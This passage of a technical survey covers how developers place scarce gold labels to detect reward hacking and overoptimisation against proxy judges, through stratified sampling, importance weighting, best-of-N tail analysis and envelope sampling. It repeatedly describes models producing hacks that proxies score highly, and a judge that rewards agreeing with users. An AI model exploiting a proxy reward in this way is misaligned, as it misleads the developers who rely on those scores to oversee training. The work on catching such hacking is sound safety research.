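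### Groups instead of individual probabilities

A developer can also divide the outputs into groups, or strata, draw a random sample from each, and weight each group's average by the group's size. For a fixed number of labels, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate. It sets the number of labels in each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its gold labels, so a group whose outputs nearly all pass needs few labels.

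The standard deviations are unknown before labelling. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate them with a smaller model. They wanted to measure a large model's accuracy on a set of questions, so they had the smaller model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Questions with ten matching answers formed one group, and the rest formed four equal groups by degree of disagreement. Each group then received labels in proportion to

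size × ( √(a(1 − a)) + 0.75 ),

where a is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.

With 70 labels, this gave a mean squared error up to 28% lower than uniform sampling, or a typical error up to about 15% lower. Across four benchmarks, it matched uniform sampling's precision with 15 to 28% fewer labels, and 22.9% fewer on average. On a test of academic knowledge, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 uniformly sampled ones, and using the true standard deviations would have improved the results very little. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the results may not carry over to free text such as clinical notes.

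The group method replaced a design that gave each question its own labelling probability and weighted its label accordingly. That design did no better than uniform sampling. When the smaller model was confident about a question that the large model found hard, the question was unlikely to be labelled, and its label had a very large weight if it was. The constant 0.75 in the group formula limits this problem. The square root is at most 0.5, so even the group that looks safest gets at least 60% of the uniform labelling rate.

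### When people's judgements arrive over time

Some developers collect human preferences continuously and choose each comparison based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this for sites that rank language models by users' votes. Each vote compares two models' answers to one prompt. The site shows users some pairs of models more often than others, usually those near the top of the ranking, and an LLM judge predicts the votes on many other prompts. The method divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site chose that pair. It also gives the judge's predictions more weight when they are more useful.

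The experiment used about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten models. A reward model simulated the users' votes. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts with only the judge's predictions. The sampling rule picked a random pair 10% of the time and otherwise a pair from the current top five.

Adding the judge reduced the mean squared error of the models' scores by 36% compared with votes alone under the same weighting. Without weighting by probability, intervals meant to contain the true difference between two models 90% of the time did so only 40% of the time for the worst-covered pair, and never for that pair under a standard method that combines votes with the judge. In a separate test of identifying the best model, uniform sampling of votes succeeded in 38% of trials, targeted sampling in 52%, and targeted sampling with the judge in 74%.

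Sargent and colleagues also prove that the site has to keep sampling human votes. Normally, the error in a pair's estimated win rate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes. If votes on the pair are noisy and the probability of asking about it falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator can improve at that rate, even with the help of a fixed judge. The site can learn how often people prefer each model only from actual votes on the pair, and if the pair's share of votes vanishes, their number grows too slowly. A judge that predicted every individual vote would remove the need for votes, but no judge can do this when votes are noisy.

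The theorem assumes that people's preferences and the judge stay the same. If the proxy loses accuracy during training, a developer has even more reason to keep labelling. A good judge does allow somewhat less labelling. In a simulation with realistic model prices, Sargent and colleagues cut evaluation costs by 53% without losing precision when the judge was perfect, by 14% when its predictions were half noise, and by almost nothing when it was useless.

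### Hacks are where the proxy is confident

The targeting methods label the outputs whose proxy scores are uncertain. But optimisation pushes the model towards outputs with high proxy scores, and the common uncertainty formula, f(1 − f), is zero when the proxy score f is 1. A developer who used it without adjustment would never label an output with a perfect score, even though a successful hack is likely to have one.

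LLM judges can also be confident for no good reason. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that stood in for physicians in the clinical experiment, on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description gave no information about the bias, its predictions were poor but its confidence averaged 91. When the description almost fully revealed the bias, its predictions were nearly perfect but its confidence averaged only 15. Labelling the low-confidence dice did no better than choosing dice at random.

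Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs and can get gold labels for 500 of them. The proxy gives 8,000 outputs a confident score of 0 or 1, and all of these scores are correct except those of 100 hacks, which it scores 1 and reviewers would score 0. It scores the other 2,000 outputs 0.5, and reviewers would pass half of them. The hacks make the proxy's average score 0.01 too high.

If the developer labels each output with probability 0.05, the chance of missing all 100 hacks is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the developer instead trusts the proxy's confidence, and labels outputs with high-confidence scores with probability 0.005 and the rest with probability 0.23, that chance rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

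When this happens, every label on a sure output agrees with the proxy, so the sure outputs appear to add no uncertainty. The reported standard error is 0.0041, but the plan's true standard error is 0.0147. The estimate is 0.01 too high on average, and a 95% confidence interval misses the true mean about two times in three. The estimator is still unbiased because it overcorrects in the other 39% of cases. Each hack a reviewer finds lowers the estimate by 1/(0.005 × 10,000) = 0.02, twice the true effect of all 100 hacks.

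The table compares several ways to use the 500 labels. The standard errors are for the mean of these 10,000 outputs.

| Plan | Chance of labelling each hack | Chance of labelling each unsure output | Chance of missing every hack | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.0107 |
| Guided by confidence | 0.5% | 23% | 61% | 0.0147 |
| Average of the two plans above | 2.75% | 14% | 6% | 0.0081 |
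| Strata by proxy score | 5% | 13% | 0.6% | 0.0072 |
| Guided by the true errors | 45% | 23% | practically 0 | 0.0043 |

The last plan is impossible in practice, because the developer would have to know which outputs are hacks. It labels hacks about 90 times as often as the confidence-guided plan.

### Keeping some labels everywhere

Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the targeted probabilities with uniform sampling, because a confidently wrong predictor can make the estimate very unstable. In the example, the equal mix does better than either plan alone. It reduces the standard error by labelling outputs with uncertain predictions more often than uniform sampling does, and it still labels enough outputs with confident predictions to be likely to find a hack.

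Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, label an initial batch, use it to estimate the predictor's errors, and pick the mix with the smallest estimated variance, allowing for some error in those estimates. On election survey data with a poorly trained predictor, sampling by uncertainty alone did worse than uniform sampling, while the tuned mix beat both. With GPT-4o's stated confidence on three text-labelling tasks, the tuned mix was essentially never worse than either method alone.

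The guarantee that the mix is no worse than uniform sampling holds for large samples and depends on good estimates of the predictor's errors. If 1% of outputs are hacks, an initial batch of 100 random labels has a 37% chance of containing none. Those labels would then provide no evidence that the high-scoring outputs are unsafe, and the method could shift labelling away from them. The method's allowance for error helps only if it is large enough, and the developer sets it using the same initial labels.

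A simpler safeguard is a floor, a minimum probability of labelling each output, whatever the proxy's confidence. With a floor of p and h hacks among the outputs, the chance of missing every hack is at most (1 − p)ʰ, or roughly e^(−ph). Keeping this below 5% requires p × h to be at least about 3. For 100 hacks, the floor has to be 3%, which uses 300 of the 500 labels. The number of labels needed is about 3 divided by the hack rate, however many outputs there are. That is about 300 labels if hacks make up 1% of the outputs and about 3,000 if they make up 0.1%, so a developer with 500 labels cannot rely on a floor to find the rarer hacks.

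Hacks score highly on the proxy, so the developer can stratify outputs by proxy score. Suppose half of the sure outputs in the example have a score of 1 and half have a score of 0. The developer could randomly choose 200 outputs with a score of 1, 260 with a score of 0.5 and 40 with a score of 0. This is as likely to find a hack as uniform sampling, and its standard error is a third lower. The 40 labels for outputs with a score of 0 are a check for good outputs that the proxy wrongly rejects. The advantage shrinks as optimisation continues, because most outputs end up in the top group. The developer then needs some other feature to divide them, such as length, topic or the score from a second judge. In best-of-N selection, the developer can use the proxy's ranking to allocate labels more finely.

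### Reusing labels from an earlier checkpoint

By the time a developer examines a new checkpoint, they may already have 1,000 gold labels from an older one. Those labels describe outputs that the new model might also write, but with different probabilities. If the developer can compute both models' probabilities for each old output, they can weight its label by

w(x) = (probability under the new model) / (probability under the old model).

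The weighted average estimates the new checkpoint's mean gold reward without any new labels. This technique is called importance sampling.

It works poorly when a few outputs have very large weights, because the estimate then depends on a few labels. With n old labels, the number of fresh labels that would be equally informative is roughly n/ρ, where ρ is the average of w² over the old model's outputs. *Importance Sampling* (2015) relates ρ to the KL divergence between the two models. Averaging w² over the old model's outputs gives the same result as averaging w over the new model's outputs. The average of w is at least e raised to the average of log w, and the average of log w over the new model's outputs is the KL divergence. So ρ is at least e^KL, and the old labels are worth at most

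n · e^(−KL)

fresh ones. At half a nat, 1,000 old labels are worth at most 607 fresh ones. At 2 nats, the limit is 135, and at 5 nats it is 7. The Reddit summariser with the strongest KL penalty ended 3.8 nats from its starting model, so 1,000 labels on the starting model's summaries would have been worth at most 22 on its own.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. At a KL of 5 nats, this means about 150 old labels before the estimate begins to be usable.

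Old labels can be worth far less than the limit. Suppose hacks rise from 1.6% of the old checkpoint's outputs to 25% of the new one's, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is only 0.48 nats, so the limit for 1,000 labels is 617. But each old hack has a weight of 15.6, ρ is about 4.5, and the labels are worth only about 223. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that this gap can be arbitrarily large, and describes a case where the KL divergence is finite but the mean squared error of the reweighted estimate is infinite.

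Reweighting also cannot recover information about outputs that are missing from the old sample. Suppose the old checkpoint wrote a hack once in 100,000 outputs, and the new one writes it half the time. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 old labels contain no example of it. In that case, the honest outputs all have a weight of 0.5. The standard effective sample size depends only on how uneven the weights are, so it is still 1,000, and the reweighted estimate shows no damage. The developer can catch this particular problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

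Harmless changes of wording also reduce the value of old labels. The twenty synonym choices in the earlier example, which added 13.9 nats, would make 1,000 old labels together worth less than a thousandth of one fresh label. Reuse is therefore most promising for short outputs and checkpoints close together in training.

Old results can help a developer decide which prompts to label next. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, fit a model to the right and wrong answers of earlier language models and use it to predict how a new model will do on each question. They favour questions whose outcome is uncertain and those that would teach them most about the new model. They then correct the predictions with the new results, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. On two collections of benchmarks, this matched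 the precision of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions.

A new checkpoint may have started hacking on prompts that look safe because every earlier checkpoint handled them well. By default, Wu and colleagues reserve 5% of the sampling probability for uniform sampling. If the new model hacks on 100 of 10,000 prompts and the history makes all 100 look certain to be fine, 500 labels have up to a 78% chance of missing every hack. Reserving half the probability for uniform sampling lowers that chance to about 8%.

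## Labelling the highest-scoring outputs in best-of-N selection

Importance weights are awkward to use when training has changed a model in many ways at once. They are simpler for best-of-N selection, because the model stays fixed and an output's weight depends only on its rank by proxy score. A developer can therefore work out in advance which ranks most need gold labels, and can use one set of labels to estimate the result of selection at many values of N.

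### Average gold reward from the ranking

As before, let u be an output's rank, the fraction of the base model's outputs that the proxy scores lower, so that the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). Gui and colleagues write Q(u) for the average gold reward of outputs at rank u. Averaging Q over the winner's rank gives the expected gold reward of best-of-N:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

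V(1) is the average over ordinary outputs. Rescaling the proxy's scores without changing their order leaves V(N) unchanged, because the formula does not use their sizes.

In best-of-N selection, the highest-scoring fraction δ of outputs supplies a share 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the winners. The top 1% of outputs supplies 1% of winners at N = 1, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. For any large N, about 63% of winners come from the top 1/N of outputs. Gui and colleagues call the behaviour of Q in this region tail calibration.

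The effect of one more draw depends on an even narrower range of ranks. The extra draw moves the highest rank drawn from below a given rank u to above it only if the first N draws all fall below u and the new one falls above it, which has probability u^N · (1 − u). This probability is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of going from 9 draws to 10 therefore depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls around the 90th percentile, and the effect of going from 99 to 100 depends mostly on whether it does so around the 99th.

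Suppose a developer draws K outputs for a prompt, ranks them by proxy score and labels them all. If N of the K are picked at random, the one with the highest proxy score has rank j, counting up from the lowest score, with probability C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sum of the labels weighted by these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of V(N) for every N up to K, so the developer doesn't need a new sample for each N.

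### When more draws can lower quality

Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If gold reward rises all the way up the proxy's ranking, more draws never lower V. If it rises and then falls near the top, V also has a single peak, and the developer can stop at the first N where another draw does not raise V. As N grows, the weights u^N · (1 − u) move steadily towards the top of the ranking, which can smooth out a turning point in Q but cannot create a new one.

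The earlier counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' single-turn claim fits this theorem, with two turns in Q and two in V. Their proof uses a theorem about a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with N.

If Q turns at most once, V has one of four shapes listed by Khalaf and colleagues: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the first extra draw, or falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking. Some of their trained proxies appeared to show grokking, so a fall in gold reward at moderate N does not prove that a larger N would be worse.

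Their example, in which V(N) rises and then falls, has an exact solution. Gold reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile, and V(N) is proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)). On a scale where the best output scores 1, V rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at N = 80.

To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes outputs with both proxy and gold scores and solves numerically for the N where V stops rising. They describe this as a one-time calibration. In their experiment with trained proxies, a reward model supplied gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all. A developer who pays physicians for gold labels can't afford that many, so they have to choose which ranks to label.

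### How errors behave at extreme scores

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose half of the outputs are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The proxy score is the gold reward plus a random error independent of quality. An output with score s is then either a good one with an error of s − 1 or a bad one with an error of s. The odds that it is good equal the error's probability density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

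The table gives the chance that an output is good under each of three error distributions, all with a scale of 1. Under Laplace errors, the probability of an error falls by a constant factor with each extra unit of size. Under Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it falls only as a power of the error's size.

| Proxy score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
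| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, so V keeps rising, although very slowly at large N. With Laplace errors, V levels off. With Student's t errors, an extreme score is almost uninformative, because a bad output with an error of 100 is nearly as likely as a good one with an error of 99. V therefore rises at first and then falls back to the average of ordinary outputs. Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for any bounded gold reward if the errors are independent of quality. They also show that mixing even a tiny share of power-law errors into Gaussian ones eventually makes V fall back in the same way.

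In this good-or-bad example, the best N under Student's t errors is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. These values barely change when the errors are three times as large. The thickness of the tail therefore largely determines the best N, and the size of the errors mainly affects the height of the peak.

Gui and colleagues checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, combining three distributions of gold reward, nine error models and six levels of correlation between proxy and gold. Each setting had 20,000 sets of 512 outputs. In the main group of 54, which used a uniform distribution of gold reward, V peaked and then fell in all 24 settings with the heaviest tails (six or fewer degrees of freedom) and in none with Gaussian or Laplace errors. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and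 reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. These simulations mostly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they confirm the mathematics but are weak evidence about real reward models.

### When bad outputs have the largest errors

The quality of the selected output can also fall below the average. Suppose both kinds of output have Gaussian errors, with a standard deviation of 2 for bad outputs and 1 for good ones. An output that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being good. The chance falls to 14% at a score of 4 and to under 2% at 5. Bad outputs have a lower average score, but their scores vary more, so they get nearly all the highest scores, and best-of-N does worse than picking at random when N is large enough.

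Gui and colleagues simulated this in six further settings where errors grew as quality fell. In four of them, V began to fall within 512 draws, and in the worst case it ended below its value under random selection. In one of the four, the proxy still ranked the better of two outputs higher 83% of the time. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion by treating selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones.

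Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example where the proxy's errors average zero at every level of gold reward. Gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and only mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the mean, have any error. As the proxy score rises, average gold reward returns to zero, because a mediocre output with a large error outscores an excellent one.

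### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. They call it catastrophic Goodhart when such a model is no better than the base model on gold reward.

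For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1, so the average score is 1.5. If training raises the share of outputs scoring above a million from one in 10^18 to one in 100,000, the average score rises to about 16.5. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats because so few outputs have changed. The quality of the other 99.999% is unchanged, so the average gold score hardly moves.

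The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training may well produce different ones. A bounded proxy, such as a judge whose scores stop at 1, rules out this failure but does not protect best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-N is safer in another respect, because its average proxy score can grow no faster than a power of log N for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). This class excludes power laws like the one above, and even with this limit on the proxy score, gold reward can still return to the average.

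Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of outputs would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Their theorem implies that light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce overoptimisation. They therefore suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on quality, although heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models would also explain them.

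If they are right, the shape of the proxy's score distribution is a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the top-scoring outputs are good or bad. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) nevertheless use it, without gold labels, in *Best-of-Tails*. They estimate how a prompt's scores are distributed near the maximum and select more cautiously when many outputs score close to it, which they call a heavy tail. Their method beat fixed selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. Gui and colleagues could not run it on their data, but a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, was worse than chance at identifying where limiting N would help.

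### Defects that a pool is too small to show

Suppose two proxies have the same Q everywhere except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. Their winners can differ only when one comes from that top fraction, so the two values of V(N) differ by at most

(range of gold reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N),

which is never more than N · δ times the range. Gui and colleagues call such tails invisible. If gold reward runs from 0 to 1 and the top 0.1% of outputs are all bad, V falls by at most 0.01 at N = 10 and by about 0.06 at N = 64. At N = 1,000, the fall can be as large as 0.63.

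A developer who will never go beyond N = 10 can therefore ignore a defect this small when estimating average quality, though not when looking for a rare, severe hack. But the developer cannot use a labelled pool to certify an N larger than the pool. In the simulations with Student's t errors and 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at N = 512, although the theorem shows that it must eventually return to the average.

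### Failures in real reward models

Gui and colleagues then looked for declines with real reward models, using tasks whose answers a program can check. In a controlled test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question included and once with the answer alone, giving 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and input format.

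The share of correct winners clearly declined in only one combination, when the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 reward model was given only the answers to the competition problems. The share peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 0.06 at N = 256. The top 1% of the model's ranking was 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the average answer. When the model was also given the question, the top 1% was 5.4 points more accurate than average, and there was no clear decline.

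The missing question alone did not cause the decline in the answer-only test. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, the decline was too small to distinguish from noise. The answer-only test had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and this change of format may have contributed to the decline. A developer who checks a proxy with gold labels should therefore give the proxy exactly the input format it will receive in use.

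The wider test used a public collection of 32 answers per prompt, written by four models from 2024. Thirteen reward models scored answers on five tasks, giving 65 combinations. For each, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in only six combinations, all on a Python programming task.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average | Best N | Fall by N = 32 |
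|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

For four of these models, the best choice was no selection. They ranked pairs of programs no better than chance, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have found the problem. The highest-scoring wrong programs were usually polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and include documentation.

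The failures also depended on which model wrote the answers being ranked. For Eurus-7B, the top four were 13 points more accurate than average on programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points less accurate on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Gold labels collected on one model's outputs may therefore mislead a developer who later applies the same reward model to another model's outputs.

### Capping N on held-out prompts

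To test whether this information is useful, the researchers used half of the prompts to set N and measured the result on the other half. If the top four answers in the first half were worse than average, they chose the best N from a list of values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept N = 32.

The cap clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 halves. Given one half where the cap helped and one where it did not, the top-four comparison rated the first as riskier 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time, and the data were insufficient to tell which measure was better. Over all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.0085 compared with always using N = 32. Soft selection, which picks at random among all 32 answers but favours higher-ranked ones, raised it by 0.0068. On the six failing combinations, both methods raised it by 0.092.

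Ranking accuracy identified the same failures here using labels on ordinary outputs, which are easy to collect, so these results do not show that a developer should replace it with a check of the top ranks. Unlike ranking accuracy, labels at the top show which values of N are safe. They also matter when a proxy is accurate overall but wrong at the top, as in the simulation where 83% accuracy did not prevent a decline. No real reward model in this test had that combination, but the pools contained only 32 answers per prompt, too few to reveal a defect in the top 1%.

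### A rule for placing the labels

A developer who has already chosen N can best estimate V(N) by labelling a random sample of best-of-N winners, assuming that labels vary equally at every rank. Under that assumption, each rank u should receive labels in proportion to its weight, N·u^(N−1), and the winners' ranks follow this distribution.

If N has not been chosen yet, it is better to divide the ranking into bands that get narrower towards the top. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 600 pass-or-fail labels and 150 prompts. For each prompt, the developer draws 64 outputs, ranks them by proxy score and labels four: the top output, one chosen at random from the next 3, one from the next 12 and one from the remaining 48. This takes 9,600 draws. Suppose the pass rates in these bands, from top to bottom, are 30%, 70%, 60% and 40%.

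| N | Winners from the top output | From the next 3 | From the next 12 | From the other 48 | Pass rate of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 17.0% | 46.1% | 30.6% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 25.0% | 44.4% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 0.57 |
| 64 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Selection helps up to about N = 16, then becomes worse than choosing at random. The calculation treats outputs in the same band as alike. A developer can avoid that assumption by weighting each label by the probability for its exact rank.

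The next table compares this plan with labelling 600 of the 9,600 outputs at random. The standard errors assume independent labels and a pass rate near one half in every band.

| N | Standard error, 150 labels per band | Standard error, 600 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| 64 | 0.041 | 0.163 |

Random labelling is better only for measuring the base model. Its estimate at N = 64 relies on about nine labels of top outputs. With the bands, the developer could usually detect a fall as small as 0.09 between N = 16 and N = 64, whereas with random labels the fall would have to be at least 0.32. Labelling 300 winners at each of those two values would detect a fall of 0.10, but it would provide little information about smaller values of N.

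The pool should be about four times as large as the N the developer expects to use. In the example, a defect in the top output affects only a quarter of the winners at N = 16, but it appears undiluted in the 150 labels on top outputs. These labels are also the most likely to reveal a hack that the base model rarely writes. If one output in 1,000 is a hack that always ranks first, about nine of the 150 top outputs will be hacks, whereas 600 random labels would include none more than half the time.

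Choosing N on half of the prompts and checking it on the other half raises the standard errors in each half by about 40%. If V is still rising at N = 64 in both halves, the developer can use N = 64, but a larger N requires a larger pool and new labels for its highest-scoring outputs.

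## Labelling outputs the base model rarely produces

If the base model writes a certain hack once in a million outputs, a pool of 64 outputs per prompt will almost never contain it, so ranking the pool by proxy score won't help reviewers find it. Training can still make that hack common, so a developer who wants to repair the proxy before training needs another way to find and label such outputs.

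Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a method they call envelope sampling. In their clinical experiment, one arm took its eight labelled notes from the base model and the other took its eight from the envelope. The falling quality and invented vital signs described earlier come from the base-model arm.

The paper uses "on-policy" for samples from the base model. In most reinforcement learning work, the term means samples from the current model during training. The paper's conclusion that on-policy sampling fails therefore applies only to base-model samples.

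### The cost of training on a wrong reward

Statisticians use the term exponential tilt for the reweighting by e^(βf(x)) that ideal training with a KL penalty produces. If π_f is the base model π tilted by the reward f, then for any model μ

E_μ[f(x)] − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π_f),

where Z is the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one. The first term on the right does not depend on μ, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when μ equals π_f. The tilt is therefore the one model that maximises the objective.

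The same identity gives the regret, which is the loss in KL-penalised gold reward from training on the wrong reward. Let h be the gold reward and r the repaired judge. The developer wants π_h but gets π_r, and the regret is exactly KL(π_r ‖ π_h) / β.

Nobody can compute the regret without knowing the gold reward of every output, so Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper limit on it. If the developer draws the outputs to label from a distribution ρ, then

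regret ≤ (β/2) × (coverage factor) × Var_ρ(h − r).

The first factor is the optimisation pressure. The last is the variance of the error that remains in the repaired judge, measured on outputs like the labelled ones. It is a variance because adding a constant to every score does not change the trained model. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under ρ, the distribution of outputs the developer labels. The calculation covers π_r, π_h and all the models obtained by blending the two rewards.

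Suppose a hack makes up one in 10,000 of the base model's outputs, and training could raise its share to half. If the developer labels base-model samples, the coverage factor is at least 5,000. The judge can then look almost perfect on the labelled outputs while the upper limit on regret remains very high.

### The distribution with the best worst case

The developer does not know the gold reward before buying labels, and so does not know which trained models the labels have to cover. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the gold reward and the repaired judge both lie within a certain distance of the original judge. Each reward in that region leads to a different trained model. For every output, they take the highest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These highest probabilities form the envelope, which they divide by its total to get a distribution to sample from.

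Suppose there are three possible outputs and two plausible rewards. Training on the first reward gives the outputs probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and training on the second gives 10%, 80% and 10%. The envelope is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which totals 1.7, so the developer should give the three outputs 47%, 47% and 6% of the labels. The coverage factor is then 1.7 whichever reward is right. Sampling only from the first model gives a factor of 8 if the second reward is right.

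The rescaled envelope has the lowest possible worst-case factor. For any distribution ρ, that factor is the maximum of the envelope divided by ρ. This maximum is at least the ratio's average over draws from ρ, which equals the envelope's total. The rescaled envelope reaches this lower bound because its ratio is the same everywhere.

The optimality applies only to the coverage factor. The remaining error also depends on ρ, and the envelope does not balance the coverage factor against ρ.

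Dandapanthula and colleagues give a formula for the envelope when the judge's error has a standard deviation of at most M over the optimised model's outputs and a range of at most S. Here the optimised model is one trained against the original, unrepaired judge. If that model writes an output with probability s, the envelope's value is

s / (s + (1 − s) · e^(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

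When βσ is 7, the envelope value is almost 1 for an output that the optimised model produces with probability one half, and 0.52 for an output it produces with probability one in 1,000. The second output is 500 times rarer but only about half as likely to be labelled.

They acknowledge that a developer typically cannot verify that the gold reward lies in the assumed region. They suggest setting M close to the typical difference between judge and gold on the optimised model's outputs, but estimating that difference requires gold labels on those outputs. In the clinical experiment, both scores ran from 0 to 1, M was 1 and S was at least 2. The gold reward could not fall outside a region that large, so the assumption was certain to hold, but it gave no information about where the judge might be wrong.

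### Drawing the samples

The developer first trains a copy of the model against the unrepaired judge, deliberately overshooting as in the earlier search for a peak. This uses computing time but no gold labels. The developer then applies rejection sampling, drawing outputs from the copy and accepting each one with a probability that is higher for outputs the copy is less likely to produce. The accepted outputs follow the envelope exactly, and only these go to reviewers.

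Rejection sampling can be very slow. In a simulation with five possible outputs, β = 2 and S = 7, each accepted output would have taken about 240,000 draws. Another method is to train the copy further with a bonus for unlikely outputs. In small simulations where the exact envelope was known, this worked every time with one kind of optimiser. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, reached the envelope in only 270 of 486 runs at the highest pressure, and in 81 when it had to estimate its updates from samples. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for a language model writing text.

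### A hundred rare failures

Dandapanthula and colleagues compare the methods exactly in a model with one good output and K bad ones. The bad outputs share a small base probability ε equally, and the judge overrates them all by the same amount. A gold label on a bad output corrects the judge only for that output.

Suppose 100 bad outputs have a combined probability of 1%, so each appears once in 10,000 draws, and the judge's error, multiplied by β, is 10. After training, each uncorrected bad output has a weight of 0.0001 × e^10, or 2.2, compared with 0.99 for the good output. If the developer corrects 99 of the bad outputs and misses one, the trained model writes the missed one 69% of the time.

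The developer therefore has to find all K bad outputs. If every draw is equally likely to produce any of K items, collecting them all takes roughly K · log K draws, with an average of about 520 for 100 items. Only one base-model sample in 100 is bad, which raises the average to about 52,000. In general, sampling from the base model needs on the order of (K/ε) · log K labels. Under enough optimisation pressure, the envelope gives every bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)), so sampling from it needs on the order of K · log K labels, however rare the bad outputs are. No distribution can improve on that order, because even sampling only bad outputs would still require collecting K different items.

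This optimality concerns how the number of labels required grows with K. For 100 bad outputs and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees that the envelope succeeds with about 1,500 labels, and it rules out a guarantee across all distributions only below about 70. These counts include repeated outputs. A developer who reuses labels for repeats would need at most 101 under any method, so the envelope would mainly reduce the number of samples drawn. It reduces labelling more clearly for long free text, where two honest outputs are almost never identical and each needs its own review.

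### A judge that rewards agreement

One of the paper's two experiments closely follows this model. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers restricted it to two replies, the correct answer and the user's. They also gave it a factual note, so it was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model with instructions to reward agreement with the user. With only two possible replies, the researchers could compute the tilted model exactly without training anything. Each gold label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true value.

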